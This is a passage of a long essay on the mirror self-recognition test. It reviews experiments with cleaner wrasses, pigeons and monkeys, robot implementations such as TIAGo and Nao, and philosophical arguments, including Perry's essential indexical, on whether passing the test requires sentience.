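This argument explains how an animal could use its reflected hand to work out that a face it has never seen is its own. But it assumes that the animal already knows the reflected hand is its own, which is a smaller version of the original problem. The animal can see its hand directly, so it could compare the hand's movement and appearance with the reflection. The claim that these abilities are necessary also seems too strong. A cleaner wrasse has no hands, so anyone who accepts the theory must either say that the fish reasons similarly about another body part or deny that it recognises itself.

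The main rival to both theories is Gallup's view that self-recognition depends on a self-concept. Mitchell compared his matching model with this view in *Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* (1997). He traced the matching model back to the psychologist Paul Guillaume and argued that it is coherent and makes accurate predictions, while the self-concept model fails on both counts. Mitchell was defending his own theory, as he did again in Mitchell (2015) against another critic. But his model clearly explains the detection step better, because it specifies what the animal compares with what. Hoffmann and colleagues also objected that Gallup doesn't explain how the "essential cognitive capacity" for handling mirrored information about oneself works.

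### Remembered appearance

Human adults recognise themselves in photographs, so they must be able to do it from memory. In the model of face recognition that Hoffmann and colleagues describe, the brain picks out the eyes, nose and mouth, works out how they are arranged, and compares the result with stored faces. The brain begins to process one's own face differently from other faces about 200 milliseconds after the face appears.

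Memory also affects how infants do in mirror tests. Boyle reports an experiment in which Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter secretly changed infants' clothing before marking them. The infants did worse than usual at recognising themselves, but much better once they had been able to see what they were wearing. Suddendorf and Butler took this as evidence that infants compare the mirror image with what they know about their appearance, although Mitchell has disputed the study. The mark test seems to require some memory of this kind in any case, because a mark is surprising only to somebody who expected to see a face without one.

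An animal can't remember its face until it has seen it, and before its first mirror it has no way to know which face to store. Mitchell suggested that the animal might start with an image of the parts of its body that it can see, a non-visual image of its body, or a mixture of the two. It could also use contingency matching, first working out that the image moves with it and then storing the face.

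In *Predictive Processing Interpretation of the Mirror Test*, O'Connor and Friedman (2022) suggest that an animal recognises itself once it can predict what its reflection will look like as it moves, a prediction that combines movement and appearance. They also argue that an animal that learns to ignore its reflection has recognised itself, even if it never inspects its own body. This seems too generous, because animals also learn to ignore a neighbour that never causes trouble, without mistaking the neighbour for themselves.

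### Can cleaner wrasses recognise their own photographs?

Photographs are useful for testing memory because they don't move. Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, photographed ten wrasses and showed them life-size prints through the glass of their tanks for five minutes at a time. They reversed each fish's own photograph to match its mirror image. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they were about as aggressive towards their own photographs (24.5 aggressive acts per showing) as towards photographs of strangers (26.6).

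The researchers then gave the fish a mirror, and all ten passed the mark test. Afterwards, the researchers showed each fish four prints in random order. Two of the prints combined one fish's face with another fish's body.

| Photograph | Average aggressive acts in five minutes |
|---|---|
| Own face, own body | 1.4 |
| Own face, stranger's body | 2.1 |
| Stranger's face, own body | 19.0 |
| Stranger's face, stranger's body | 20.2 |

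The fish evidently used the face to tell the prints apart. They sometimes rushed at prints showing their own face in the first 20 seconds and then mostly left them alone, but they kept bumping and biting at prints showing a stranger's face. The prints did not move, so neither contingency nor kinesthetic-visual matching can explain the difference. The fish must have remembered something about the face they had seen in the mirror.

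The fish may have remembered the face as that of a harmless neighbour rather than their own, since they had spent more than a week beside it without coming to harm. Kohda and colleagues tested this with eight other fish. Many territorial animals tolerate a neighbour that stays in its own territory but attack it if it disappears and then comes back. The researchers let pairs of fish get used to each other through glass, hid them from each other for a day, and then showed each fish its neighbour's face on an unfamiliar body. They also showed each fish its own face on an unfamiliar body after covering its mirror for a day. The fish were aggressive 9.1 times towards the neighbour's face, 17.5 times towards a stranger's, and 1.5 times towards their own.

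So the fish did not treat their own faces like those of neighbours they had known for a few days. But they had passed the mark test several months earlier and had lived with a mirror ever since, so their own faces were much more familiar. The researchers argued that any returning neighbour should provoke more aggression, however familiar it is. They could have tested this with neighbours that had lived side by side for just as long.

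Their third experiment gives the best evidence that the fish connect the face with their own bodies. The researchers took eight fish that had lived with a mirror for a week but had never taken the mark test, and showed each one a photograph of itself with a brown spot added to the throat. Six of them scraped their throats within an hour, although nothing was there. None did so when shown a photograph of itself without the spot, or one of a familiar fish with a spot. Familiarity alone can't explain this, since the other fish was familiar too.

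The fish scraped their throats only 22 times in total. One fish accounted for 14 of these, and three fish scraped only once each. The researchers also always showed the marked self-photograph before the unmarked one, so the fish may have lost interest by the time they saw the second. Observers who did not know which photograph the fish had seen scored only five of the 16 recordings.

Still, throat scraping seems rare enough that even one scrape is informative. In the mirror test, none of the first ten fish scraped its throat during a combined 40 hours without a visible mark. In the photograph test, six fish scraped more when they saw their own marked photograph and none scraped less. If the photographs made no difference, a result this one-sided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The order of the photographs could still have affected the result, so another laboratory should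 repeat the test with the order randomised.

It's also odd that the fish scraped at all. A woman who sees a photograph of herself doctored to show ink on her cheek probably won't reach for a tissue, because she knows that a photograph doesn't show her current state. The fish may have taken the photograph for a mirror. If so, they had still learned to treat this particular face as a guide to the state of their own throats.

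Kohda and colleagues concluded that wrasses recognise themselves by a mental image of the face, not by matching movements. That conclusion is reasonable for photographs, but it does not explain how the fish first recognised themselves in the mirror. The researchers suggested that the fish check whether the reflection moves with them and then form an image of the face. Nobody yet knows whether a wrasse could pass the mark test before forming that image.

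### Using a mirror to find other things

Many animals can use a mirror without recognising themselves in it. Milius reported in *Pigs use mirrors* that most pigs with some experience of mirrors could find a food bowl from its reflection, whereas inexperienced pigs tended to look behind the mirror. According to Boyle, monkeys can also use mirrors to find food and locate other monkeys.

Using a mirror to find an object requires only a visual transformation. If a bowl appears to be one metre behind the glass, it is one metre in front of it. A pig can learn this rule without recognising itself in the mirror. People seem to make the adjustment automatically. Ritchie and Carlson (2010), in *Mirror, mirror, on the wall, is that even my hand at all?*, cited evidence that we treat objects seen in a mirror as lying within reach, but noted that the mechanism was still unknown.

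Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, reportedly argued in a Facebook discussion that recognising others in a mirror is easier than recognising yourself, because to recognise yourself you also have to notice that what you see corresponds to what you are trying to do. This seems right for an animal's first encounter with a mirror, when it has no memory of its face. A clever observer might be an exception. The rule that locates the bowl also places the animal in the mirror exactly where the observer is standing, so the observer might work out by geometry that the animal is itself. But it would still have to know where its own body is in the space it sees, so it would need some other way to connect the image with its body.

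Some monkeys can relate their own movements to the movements they see in a mirror. Itakura taught Japanese macaques to reach for things while they could see their hands only in a mirror. They learned to choose a box with food in it and to press lighted keys in the right order, but they still failed tests of self-recognition. The macaques may have treated the reflected hand as something they could control, like a cursor on a screen.

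Boyle uses such cases to criticise Mitchell's inductive theory. Monkeys know something about mirrors and, because they can see much of their bodies, about their own appearance. Mitchell attributes their failure to recognise themselves to a lack of kinesthetic-visual matching, but Boyle asks why information from that source should let them do so if information from their eyes does not. One possible answer is that a monkey cannot see its own face and its limbs look much like any other monkey's, whereas the body position it feels can only be its own.

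That answer would help Mitchell, but it doesn't explain Itakura's macaques, which could already relate the movements of their own hands to a reflection. Perhaps they learned this only for the hand and only because they were rewarded with food, and never noticed that the face in the mirror also moved with them. The evidence from untrained monkeys is poor. Boccia reported that four of 15 pigtail macaques moved slowly while watching themselves in a mirror, as if to test it, but Heyes objected that Boccia did not say how often they moved like that when they weren't looking. Boyle thinks monkeys have the information they need but fail at the last step, because it is hard to have the thought "that's me".

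## Have trained animals and robots passed the test?

If a monkey has the information it needs to recognise itself but fails to combine it, training might supply what is missing. Psychologists have trained pigeons and monkeys to pass the mark test, and engineers have built robots that carry out some of the steps. We know how these animals and robots came to respond to the mark, because somebody taught or programmed them, but nobody knows how an untrained chimpanzee comes to do so.

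### Skinner's pigeons

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner wanted to explain behaviour by an animal's history of rewards, without referring to its mind. In 1981, Skinner, Robert Epstein and Robert Lanza reported that three pigeons had passed the mark test after learning two simple skills. *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* (Epstein and Koerner, 1986) describes the procedure in detail.

The experimenters first taught each bird to peck at its own body, which pigeons don't normally do. With no mirror present, they stuck blue dots one at a time on parts of its body that it could see, and gave it food after an unpredictable number of pecks. They separately taught it to use a mirror. The bird got food for pecking blue dots on the walls and floor, then for pecking places where a dot had briefly appeared, and finally for turning round to peck a place where a dot had flashed while the bird was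 facing the mirror. All the training took 10 to 15 hours over ten days. The bird never saw a dot on its body while the mirror was there.

For the test, the experimenters stuck a blue dot on each pigeon's breast and put a white bib around its neck. A bird standing upright could just see the dot in the mirror, but if it lowered its head to look, the bib covered the dot. None of the three birds pecked at the dot during three minutes without the mirror. With the mirror available, each bird approached it and within seconds began to peck at the part of the bib that hid the dot. Three observers counted 29 of these responses in three minutes, although the birds got no food for them. One bird also wore the bib without a dot and did not peck there in five minutes with the mirror.

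Epstein and Koerner noted that this was more than ten times the rate Gallup had reported for chimpanzees. But the rate is weak evidence of recognition, because animals that get food after an unpredictable number of pecks tend to keep pecking long after the food stops. Epstein (1981) reports in *On Pigeons and People* that the last bird went on for more than six minutes.

Epstein (1985), in *On the Columban Simulations*, argued that the birds were not just searching for dots, because almost every dot they had seen in training had appeared behind them. A searching bird should have turned round, and none did. That rules out a search of the walls, but the birds had also learned to peck dots on their bodies, and seeing a dot they could not reach might have triggered that habit. The experimenters could have checked this by showing them another pigeon with a dot on its breast. Kohda's group later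 ran a similar check with wrasses.

Even if the birds aimed accurately, they may never have recognised the reflection as themselves. They had learned to convert a position in the mirror into a position in the room. For a dot on the bird's own breast, this rule gives a point just below its beak. A pigeon that follows the rule will peck there whether or not it recognises itself, much as a pig can use a mirror to find a food bowl. The dot test therefore did not require the detection step. Pigeons may still be capable of that step, since Toda and Watanabe found in 2008 that the birds notice whether a video image moves in time with them.

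Epstein and Koerner argued that chimpanzees and children pass because they too have learned to touch spots on their bodies and to use mirrors. A chimpanzee that happens to clean its teeth in front of a mirror, for example, dislodges more food when it follows the image, so it learns to use the image as a guide. They said this account would become less credible if a chimpanzee or child passed without one of the two skills, and more credible if other animals passed once they had learned both.

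Monkeys seem to be a problem for this account because they don't use a mirror to inspect their faces, even though they seem to have both skills. They inspect marks on their wrists and can find food with a mirror. Evidently, having both skills is not enough if the animal never combines them.

### Have other laboratories repeated the result?

Roger Thompson and two colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with two pigeons in 1982 and gave up on one of them after nearly a year. Epstein and Koerner objected that this was a failure of training. If a bird never learns the two skills, it cannot show what a bird with both would do. Thompson told them he had "no doubt" about the original result. *Sneaking a peek* (Ünver, Garland and colleagues, 2017) lists two more failures, which Thompson and Contie reported in 1986 and 1994.

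By contrast, Cheney reported in 1984 that all four of his pigeons had passed. Emiko Uchino and Shigeru Watanabe trained two more, and both passed (*Self-recognition in pigeons revisited*, 2014). Uchino and Watanabe thought it crucial that the birds made the same movement and earned the same food in both parts of the training, and practised each part enough. These requirements might also explain why monkeys do not combine their skills. A monkey reaches for food when it uses a mirror, but it grooms itself with different movements and gets no food for it.

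Ünver and colleagues found that pigeons looking for hidden food relied on their peripheral vision rather than the mirror. Pigeons can see much of what is beside and behind them, so Skinner's birds may have seen some of the training flashes directly. But they could not see through the bib, so peripheral vision does not explain their behaviour in the test. Nine birds in three laboratories have succeeded, so the basic result seems sound, although it depends heavily on how the experimenters train the birds.

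### Monkeys that learned to use the mirror on themselves

In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues in Shanghai trained rhesus monkeys by sitting them in front of a mirror and shining a laser on their faces. The monkeys could see the spot only in the mirror, but they could also feel it because the laser irritated their skin. After two to five weeks of training, they touched spots they could see but not feel, as well as odourless dye. Back in their cages, five of the seven trained monkeys used a mirror to explore parts of their bodies they could not normally see. Four monkeys that had a mirror but no training did none of this.

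Hoffmann and colleagues suggested that feeling and seeing the spot at the same time may teach a monkey which place in the reflection corresponds to which place on its skin. But the training was similar to the test, so a monkey that has learned to touch its face where it sees a spot in the mirror will probably also touch a spot of dye there.

The Shanghai group dealt with this in 2017 by keeping the monkey's body out of the training. Three monkeys, with their heads fixed, learned to touch a laser spot on a board beside them that they could see only in the mirror. When the researchers first moved the spot to the monkeys' faces, all three touched it. They also passed the standard mark test, and in their cages they used a mirror to inspect parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see.

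Touching the spot on the face is weak evidence of self-recognition, because the monkeys had learned much the same rule as the pigeons, and the rule works for a face as well as for a board. The monkeys' inspection of their own bodies is better evidence, because there was no spot to find and the researchers had not trained them to do it. Similar behaviour had convinced Gallup that his chimpanzees recognised themselves before he put any dye on them. A monkey that still took the reflection for another monkey would seem to have little reason to use the mirror to look at hidden parts of its own body.

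A later experiment with one Japanese macaque reduced the role of rewards further. For two weeks, the researchers gently touched her and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a full-length mirror. Afterwards, when they shone a laser pointer on a part of her body that she could see only in the mirror, she repeatedly touched the spot. She also groomed such parts without prompting. According to *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, she got food to keep her calm but never as a reward for touching herself. The result fits the Shanghai findings, although we can't tell from one animal how often this training works.

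The training probably did more than make the monkeys interested in marks. *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (Anderson and Gallup, 2011) describes an attempt to interest small monkeys called marmosets by marking them with chocolate paste. The marmosets still did not use the mirror to explore the mark.

Anderson and Gallup were also cautious about what training achieves. In an earlier study, Japanese macaques learned to fetch food with a tool while watching their hand on a video screen. Some of their brain cells then responded when an object approached the hand, whether the monkey saw this directly or only on the screen. The researchers thought the monkeys had learned to treat the image as their hand. Anderson and Gallup found it unclear how this related to self-recognition that develops without training.

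In *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, a commentary on the second Shanghai study, Liu, Liu and Huang (2017) questioned whether a monkey's usual failure shows that it lacks self-awareness. The training might have revealed an ability the monkeys already had, or it might have created one. Either way, the monkeys were almost certainly sentient before their training. It is hard to believe that a few weeks with a mirror gave them the capacity to feel, and the 2015 procedure depended on the laser irritating them from the start.

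### How simple could a machine be?

Pigeons and monkeys can presumably feel, so testing them cannot show that something without feelings could pass. In 2007 the engineer Pentti Haikonen argued that very simple machinery can pass the mirror test, and that a pass alone therefore does not demonstrate self-consciousness. He also outlined a more complex machine that would pass and that one might consider self-conscious. If he is right, we would have to look inside the two machines to tell them apart.

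A simple machine of this sort could be a box with a lamp that blinks in a random pattern, a light sensor, a colour sensor and a wiper across its front. The wiper moves whenever the incoming light blinks in the same pattern as the box's own lamp and the colour sensor detects red. The box would wipe a red sticker off its front when facing a mirror, but would do nothing when facing another box with a sticker, because the other lamp would blink in a different pattern. It can therefore distinguish itself from another marked box, which Skinner's pigeons never had to do. But it cannot tell where the sticker is, and its designer chose in advance what counts as a match and how to respond to red.

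The roboticist Alan Winfield proposed a simpler case in Robohub's *Robot know thyself* (2012). A robot compares its camera image with a stored picture of itself and, if they match, lights a lamp to signal "that's me!" Winfield thought that this should make us sceptical of claims that robots have passed the mirror test, and that we need to examine how such robots work.

His robot performs only the detection step, and it relies on appearance alone, so a photograph of the robot would also light the lamp. The comparison also doesn't refer to the robot as itself. If the designer replaced the stored picture with one of another robot, the same program would detect that robot. We read the lamp as "that's me" only because the designer chose the picture and told us how to interpret the signal.

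### What did Nico do?

Yale Daily News reported a plan to test Nico, a humanoid robot at Yale University that is sometimes cited as having passed. Justin Hart, a doctoral student, planned to have Nico learn a three-dimensional model of its body and its colouring. He would then change part of its appearance and have the robot identify the change in a mirror. Hart expected to run the test within a few months, so the article reported no result.

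In 2012 Hart and his supervisor, Brian Scassellati, published work on an earlier stage of the problem. The robot Nico observed its own hand in a mirror in several poses and used these observations to work out where reflected things were in the room. This is an achievement because a robot that knows the geometry can in principle locate a mark wherever the mirror stands. But it is not a mark test, and Nico did not have to discover that the hand was its own. In 2020 Lanillos and colleagues wrote that robots still could not pass the original test as animals do.

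Hart told the newspaper that a self-aware robot is only one that somebody has programmed to know itself, not one that thinks or feels. Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at the Honda Research Institute, called Nico's planned ability "purely an image-processing program".

### Robots that recognise their own movements

Lanillos and colleagues concentrated on the detection step. Their robot, TIAGo, has one arm and a camera in its head. It waved the arm left and right, pausing at random so that another robot waving at a steady rhythm could not match it. One neural network, trained beforehand, estimated whether movement in the camera image matched the arm's movement. Another learned during the session where the hand should appear in the image for each joint position.

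When the robot first faced a mirror, it could not predict where its hand would appear, and it did not recognise itself. After 10 to 20 seconds of practice, its predictions became accurate. For each new observation, the program added up two kinds of evidence: how well it had predicted the hand's position, and how likely it was that the arm had caused the movement.

In the first part, the program subtracts ½(*e*/*σ*)² from a running score, where *e* is the distance by which the prediction missed and *σ* is the usual size of a miss. A miss of the usual size lowers the score by 0.5. A miss four times as large lowers it by 8, which means the observation was about 3,000 times less likely than one that matched the prediction exactly. A few large errors can therefore outweigh many small ones, so the program soon detects a stranger who waves at slightly the wrong moment.

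The researchers placed the robot in ten positions in front of the mirror and ran the program ten times in each. It identified the image as its own every time. It also correctly rejected another robot of the same type and a person who tried to copy it. The researchers conceded that it would mistake a perfectly synchronised partner for itself, as contingency matching predicts. They also noticed that the robot's estimate of its own arm position sometimes shifted towards another agent's hand, causing it to make movements that looked like imitation.

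The robot learned how its arm appeared in a mirror without being told where the mirror was. But its designers gave it the network that judged whether a movement matched its own, assumed that only one thing would be moving, and decided that controlling an image would count as recognising itself. The experiment used no mark, and the robot had not learned to relate places in the reflection to places it could touch.

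Sun, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Body Discovery of Embodied AI*, gave a program less information about its body, but tested it only in simulation. The program can send several control signals but has no information about what they do. It sends them in random order, sometimes sending none, and records how each object in the room changes. If an object changes more on average after a certain signal than after no signal, that object may be part of the program's body.

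To check whether the difference could be a coincidence, the program shuffles the record of which signal it sent when. Suppose a lamp changes all five times the program sends a signal and none of the five times it sends nothing. Ten moments can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only two of those produce a difference this large, so it would arise by chance about 0.8% of the time. The program can apply a stricter threshold when it tests many objects at once.

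In the mirror version, Sun and colleagues added a virtual mirror that copied everything in front of it. The program had to find both the objects it controlled and their reflections. With the strictest threshold, it found 88% of them when the objects were robotic dogs, and about 95% of its selections were correct. It did better with drones and lights. With the joints of a robotic arm, it found 97%, but 29% of its selections were wrong.

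These results provide little evidence about self-recognition in the ordinary sense. Like the monkey with a joystick, the program identified what it controlled, and it classified a light as part of its body if it could switch the light on. It received a list of objects and their properties rather than an image, and it did not have to work out which objects were real and which were reflections.

### The robot that reaches for a sticker

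Hoffmann and colleagues assumed the detection step and worked on the rest of the task. They trained a neural network on 800 photographs of their Nao robot's reflection to predict how the robot's face would look at each angle of the head.

The program then had to tell a sticker from an ordinary prediction error. The network predicted some parts of the face badly even without a sticker, especially the eyes, where small changes in light make a large difference. So at each point in the image, the program subtracted the average error from the current error and divided the result by the variance, which measures how much the error usually fluctuates there.

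Suppose the prediction is 20 shades of grey too dark at a point on the cheek and at a point on the eye. The error on the cheek is usually 2, with a variance of 1, so the cheek scores (20 − 2)/1 = 18. The error on the eye is usually 10, with a variance of 25, so the eye scores only (20 − 10)/25 = 0.4. The higher score shows that the same error is much more unusual on the cheek. When Hoffmann and colleagues left out the variance, the program flagged many parts of the face and did not pick out the mark properly.

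A second, much smaller network then converts the position of the mark in the image into angles for five joints in the head and left arm. The researchers trained this network with hand-guided reaches to different places on the face, then tested the robot with sticky notes of several colours and sizes, moving the note after each reach. They showed examples of successful reaches but did not report how often the robot succeeded. After retraining, the system also worked on a second Nao with a very different face.

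This robot located marks at positions that varied from trial to trial, which is more than the box with the wiper could do. But it had learned only which arm position goes with which point in the image when the mirror is at a fixed distance, and did not work out how a mirror relates to its body. If somebody moved the mirror, the robot would probably miss the mark. It also never checked whose reflection it was, so it would presumably reach for its own face if it saw an identical robot with a sticker. Hoffmann and colleagues would not count that as a pass in an animal.

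A robot could learn some of what the researchers supplied. They described earlier work by Fuke and colleagues, who proposed that a robot could locate the unseen parts of its face by touching them with its hand and combining the felt contact with an estimate of where the hand had moved.

| Case | What it learned | What people supplied | Did it detect itself? | Did it locate the mark on itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
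| Pigeons (1981) | To peck dots on its body and find dots with a mirror | Lessons and food | Not shown | Yes |
| Rhesus monkeys (2017) | To touch a spot seen only in a mirror | Lessons with a board | Probably, given how they used mirrors later | Yes |
| Winfield's imagined robot | Nothing | The stored picture and the lamp | Yes, by appearance | No |
| Nico | Where reflected things are in the room | Knowledge that the hand was its own | No, assumed | Planned, but no result reported |
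| TIAGo (2020) | How its arm looks in a mirror | A movement detector and the rule for deciding "me" | Yes, by movement | No |
| Nao (2020) | How its face looks and how to reach points on it | The assumption that the image is of itself, and the example reaches | No, assumed | Yes |
| Simulated agents (2025) | Which objects it controls | A list of objects and a statistical test | Only as something it controls | No |

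None of these machines completed the whole task. TIAGo recognised its reflection but had no mark to find, while the Nao found marks but could not recognise its reflection. Combining the two seems feasible, since Pablo Lanillos worked on both robots and the Nao team assumed that their robot could recognise itself by movement much as TIAGo does. One program would search the face for a mark only if the other found that the image moved with the robot. A combined robot should ignore a marked twin that moves independently, which the Nao alone probably would not.

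### Does a pass count if somebody built the subject to pass?

Gallup objected to the pigeon experiment, arguing that an animal should use the mirror to explore its own body before anyone marks it. Nautilus compared the pigeons to a student who passes a multiple-choice exam by memorising the answers. De Waal said it takes enormous effort to make pigeons do what apes and elephants do spontaneously the first time they see a mark on themselves in a mirror.

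The comparison with the student is unfair to the pigeons, since nobody had shown them the answer and they had to combine two skills in a new situation. The comparison fits the Nao much better, because the researchers moved its arm to the marks during training. Epstein and Koerner also replied that chimpanzees and children have long learning histories too. But nobody gives a chimpanzee food for touching dots before the test. The more steps a trainer or designer supplies, the less we learn from a pass about what the subject could do by itself.

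Anderson and Gallup made the same point about robots in a passage that Lanillos and colleagues quoted and largely agreed with. The mechanisms of a machine programmed to imitate features of self-recognition need not be "the same, similar, or even remotely related" to an animal's. This is a good reason not to use the Nao to explain how chimpanzees pass.

The robots show that passing the mirror test does not logically require sentience. We can't learn how birds fly from an aeroplane, but it does show that flying does not require flapping. If passing were impossible without feeling, we could not describe every step without mentioning feeling. The robots give us descriptions of how to recognise one's own movement, find an unexpected mark and reach for it, all without mentioning feeling. The argument holds whoever supplied the steps. It also matters little that nobody has yet put them all in one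 machine, since a consistent design is enough to show that something is logically possible.

A defender of the claim could still say that the robots feel something, but would need evidence for this from outside the mark test. A more promising defence is to weaken the claim: perhaps a machine prepared by people can pass without feeling, but only a sentient creature could learn to pass without help. The robots count less clearly against this version, because TIAGo's designers decided that it should wave its arm in front of the mirror, and the Nao's designers decided that it should reach for whatever looked new. Still, TIAGo learned how its arm looks in a mirror within seconds and without any reward, so at least part of the learning can be mechanical. A chimpanzee seems to touch the mark out of curiosity, and some people would say that curiosity involves feeling.

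An engineer could test this by giving a robot only a general tendency to examine anything unexpected on its body. The robot would learn about its body by moving and touching itself before it saw a mirror or a sticker for the first time. If it reached for its own face when it saw its reflection with a sticker on it, but not when it saw an identical robot with a sticker, critics could no longer say that its designers had taught it the answer. A critic could still doubt that the robot was really curious, but would then have to explain what real curiosity adds to the behaviour.

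## Does learning something new about oneself need more than detection?

Even if an engineer combined TIAGo's movement detector with the Nao's reaching program, a critic could say that the robot had learned nothing about itself, because all it did was attach the label "self" to an image and move its arm. Written out as premises, the objection is:

1. A device can label an image "self" by mechanical processing alone.
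2. Passing the mark test also requires a new belief about oneself, such as "there is a mark on my forehead".
3. That belief requires something that the label does not supply.

If all three premises are true, a device that can only label images cannot pass. But this does not show that passing requires sentience unless we add a fourth premise, that no mechanical process could supply what the label lacks. This premise is easy to assume without noticing, and most of the disagreement is about it.

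The second premise is true only if a "pass" means that the subject touches the mark because it has learned that the mark is on itself. Touching the mark is not enough, because Skinner's pigeons pecked in the right place and may have had no belief about themselves.

The argument has no clear author, but parts of it appear in *Yale Creates First Self-Aware Robot?*, a 2012 discussion of the robot Nico on the forum LessWrong. One commenter imagined a robot that works out that an image is its reflection because their movements match, and then identifies changes in its own appearance. These are the argument's two steps in order, but the commenter thought a robot might do both. Another comment gave more weight to detection, and described it as "less important" for a robot to take its identity for granted and only update its self-model.

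A later LessWrong post, *The Mirror Test Is Complicated*, divides passing the test into five steps. The animal has to notice that its reflection behaves unlike other animals, match its own movements to the reflection, realise that it is looking at its own body, connect the mark in the image with a mark on that body, and care enough to groom itself. The post treats the fourth step, the inference, as a separate task, but concludes that an animal needs only a map of its body to pass. This in effect rejects the argument's fourth premise.

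### The inference as a calculation

A flat mirror stands at *x* = 0, where *x* is the distance in metres from the glass into the room, *y* is the distance to one side and *z* is the height above the floor. A robot sees a mark at (−1.0, 0.05, 1.6), apparently a metre behind the glass. To find where the mark really is, the robot's program changes the sign of the first number, which gives (1.0, 0.05, 1.6), a point in the room a metre in front of the glass.

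The program also has to know where the robot is. Suppose the robot's sensors put the centre of its head at (1.1, 0, 1.5), and it is facing the mirror with positive *y* on its right. Subtraction then gives the position of the mark relative to the head:

- forward: 1.1 − 1.0 = 0.10 metres
- right: 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 metres
- up: 1.6 − 1.5 = 0.10 metres

A point 10 cm forward, 5 cm to the right and 10 cm up from the centre of the head is on the forehead. The program has worked out something about the robot's body that the robot's camera could not have recorded without the mirror.

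The program still needs the label "self" here. If the glass were a window with a marked twin behind it, the robot could have the same view, but the mark would be at (−1.0, 0.05, 1.6), 2.1 metres in front of the robot's head. A robot that mistook the window for a mirror would reach for its own forehead, which has no mark. The program should therefore change the sign only if the image is a reflection, which it can check by testing whether the face in the image moves when the robot does.

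The label does not contain the position of the mirror or of the robot's head, and small errors in either can matter. If the program placed the mirror 5 cm too close to the robot, its calculated position for the mark would be off by 10 cm, in the middle of the robot's head. A program with a model of the head's shape could reject that result and correct its estimate of the mirror's position. Justin Hart described a similar problem for Nico in a remark that Slashdot's *Robot Learning To Recognize Itself In Mirror* reproduced from the BBC. He called it a spatial reasoning task for the robot to understand that its arm was not on the other side of the mirror.

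The third premise is therefore true, but it doesn't help the argument. The robot can't work out where the mark is from a label alone, but it can from a label, a body model and some subtraction. A critic will probably reply that three numbers in a computer's memory are not a belief. The critic could mean that a real belief can guide many different actions, that it has to be about oneself as oneself, or that there is something it feels like to have it.

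### Using the new fact in many ways

A woman who learns that there is ink on her cheek can wipe it with either hand, ask for a tissue, put off having her photograph taken, or look for a leaking pen. She can also do these things after she has walked away from the mirror. The Nao could not even have used the information from the image to reach with its other arm, so on this reading it did not acquire a belief.

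There is some evidence that young children do more than this. In the clothing experiment by Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter, the infants wore unfamiliar trousers and the mark was on their legs, so those who passed could not have relied on a habit of touching their faces in front of mirrors. Boyle reports that infants did better once they had seen the trousers, which also suggests that they combined what they knew about their clothes with what they saw in the reflection.

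It is unclear which step the trousers disrupted. An infant who sees strange trousers in the mirror may doubt that the legs are hers, which would be a failure of detection. Or she may know that the legs are hers but take the mark for part of the trousers, because she doesn't remember how they looked without it. In that case, the inference failed even though detection succeeded. Testing whether the infants still recognised their faces in the same mirror would help to separate these explanations.

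The gorillas that reportedly wiped the mark off in a corner, where they could no longer see their reflection, could still use what they had learned from the mirror, which is another sign of flexibility.

An engineer could give a robot the same kind of flexibility, without requiring it to feel anything, by storing the three numbers where all its programs can read them. One program could plan a reach with either arm, another could report the mark in words, and a third could stop the robot from leaning its forehead against a clean wall. The robot would keep the information after somebody removed the mirror and delete it after wiping the mark off.

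The strongest objection to this account is that the uses of a belief can't be completely listed. The woman can connect the ink on her cheek with anything else she knows, including things no designer could have anticipated. Boyle describes a related standard for conceptual thought, which the philosopher Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint. A creature that meets it can freely recombine the parts of its thoughts, so if it can think that the bone is on the tree, it can also think that the tree is on the bone. A robot with three programs that read one memory falls far short of this standard.

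However, a program does not need a separate rule for each use of a fact. It can store facts as statements and use general rules of logic to combine a new fact with any other statement it holds. It may do this slowly or miss relevant combinations, but those are limits on its intelligence and would not show that a lack of feeling causes them.

The mark test also probably doesn't require so much flexibility. A chimpanzee that touches its marked brow has shown one way of using the fact that it has a mark there. Boyle thinks that recognising oneself takes some flexibility in how one represents oneself, but explicitly declines to claim that animals that recognise themselves meet Evans's standard. If passing required a flexible belief, researchers would have to withdraw many of the passes they have credited until they had tested whether the animals could use the fact in other ways.

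### Perry and the trail of sugar

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round, but he never caught up. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was trying to catch, and he rearranged the torn sack in his cart.

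Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Since he was that shopper, the belief was about him, but it did not make him look in his own cart. He changed his behaviour because he came to believe something he would express as "I am making a mess".

Learning that John Perry was making a mess would explain why Perry stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings back the word "I". If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, learning this would not have made him stop. A more detailed description has the same problem. If Perry had believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would also have had to believe that he was that philosopher. He could have been wrong about this, because he had shaved or gone to another store, and still been right that he was making a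 mess.

"I" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. Perry called some indexicals essential because replacing them with a name or description spoils the explanation of what somebody does. In another of his examples, a professor knows all day that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he comes to believe that it starts now. In a third, a hiker lost in the wilderness may know the best route from Gilmore Lake, but he can't follow it until he believes that the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake.

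Perry also considered a supermarket with mirrors at the ends of the counter. Suppose he had seen a man with a leaking sack in a mirror and not realised that the man was himself. He could have pointed at the reflection and truly said that this man was making a mess, but he would still have kept going.

A chimpanzee could make the same mistake. It might see a red brow in the mirror and believe "that one has a red brow", which would be a true belief about itself. To act appropriately, it needs the first-person belief "my brow is red". Perry's example therefore clarifies the third premise. A label that only identifies the image as a particular animal, even the right one, may not affect what the subject does about its own face.

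### Why "that's me" can be a mistake

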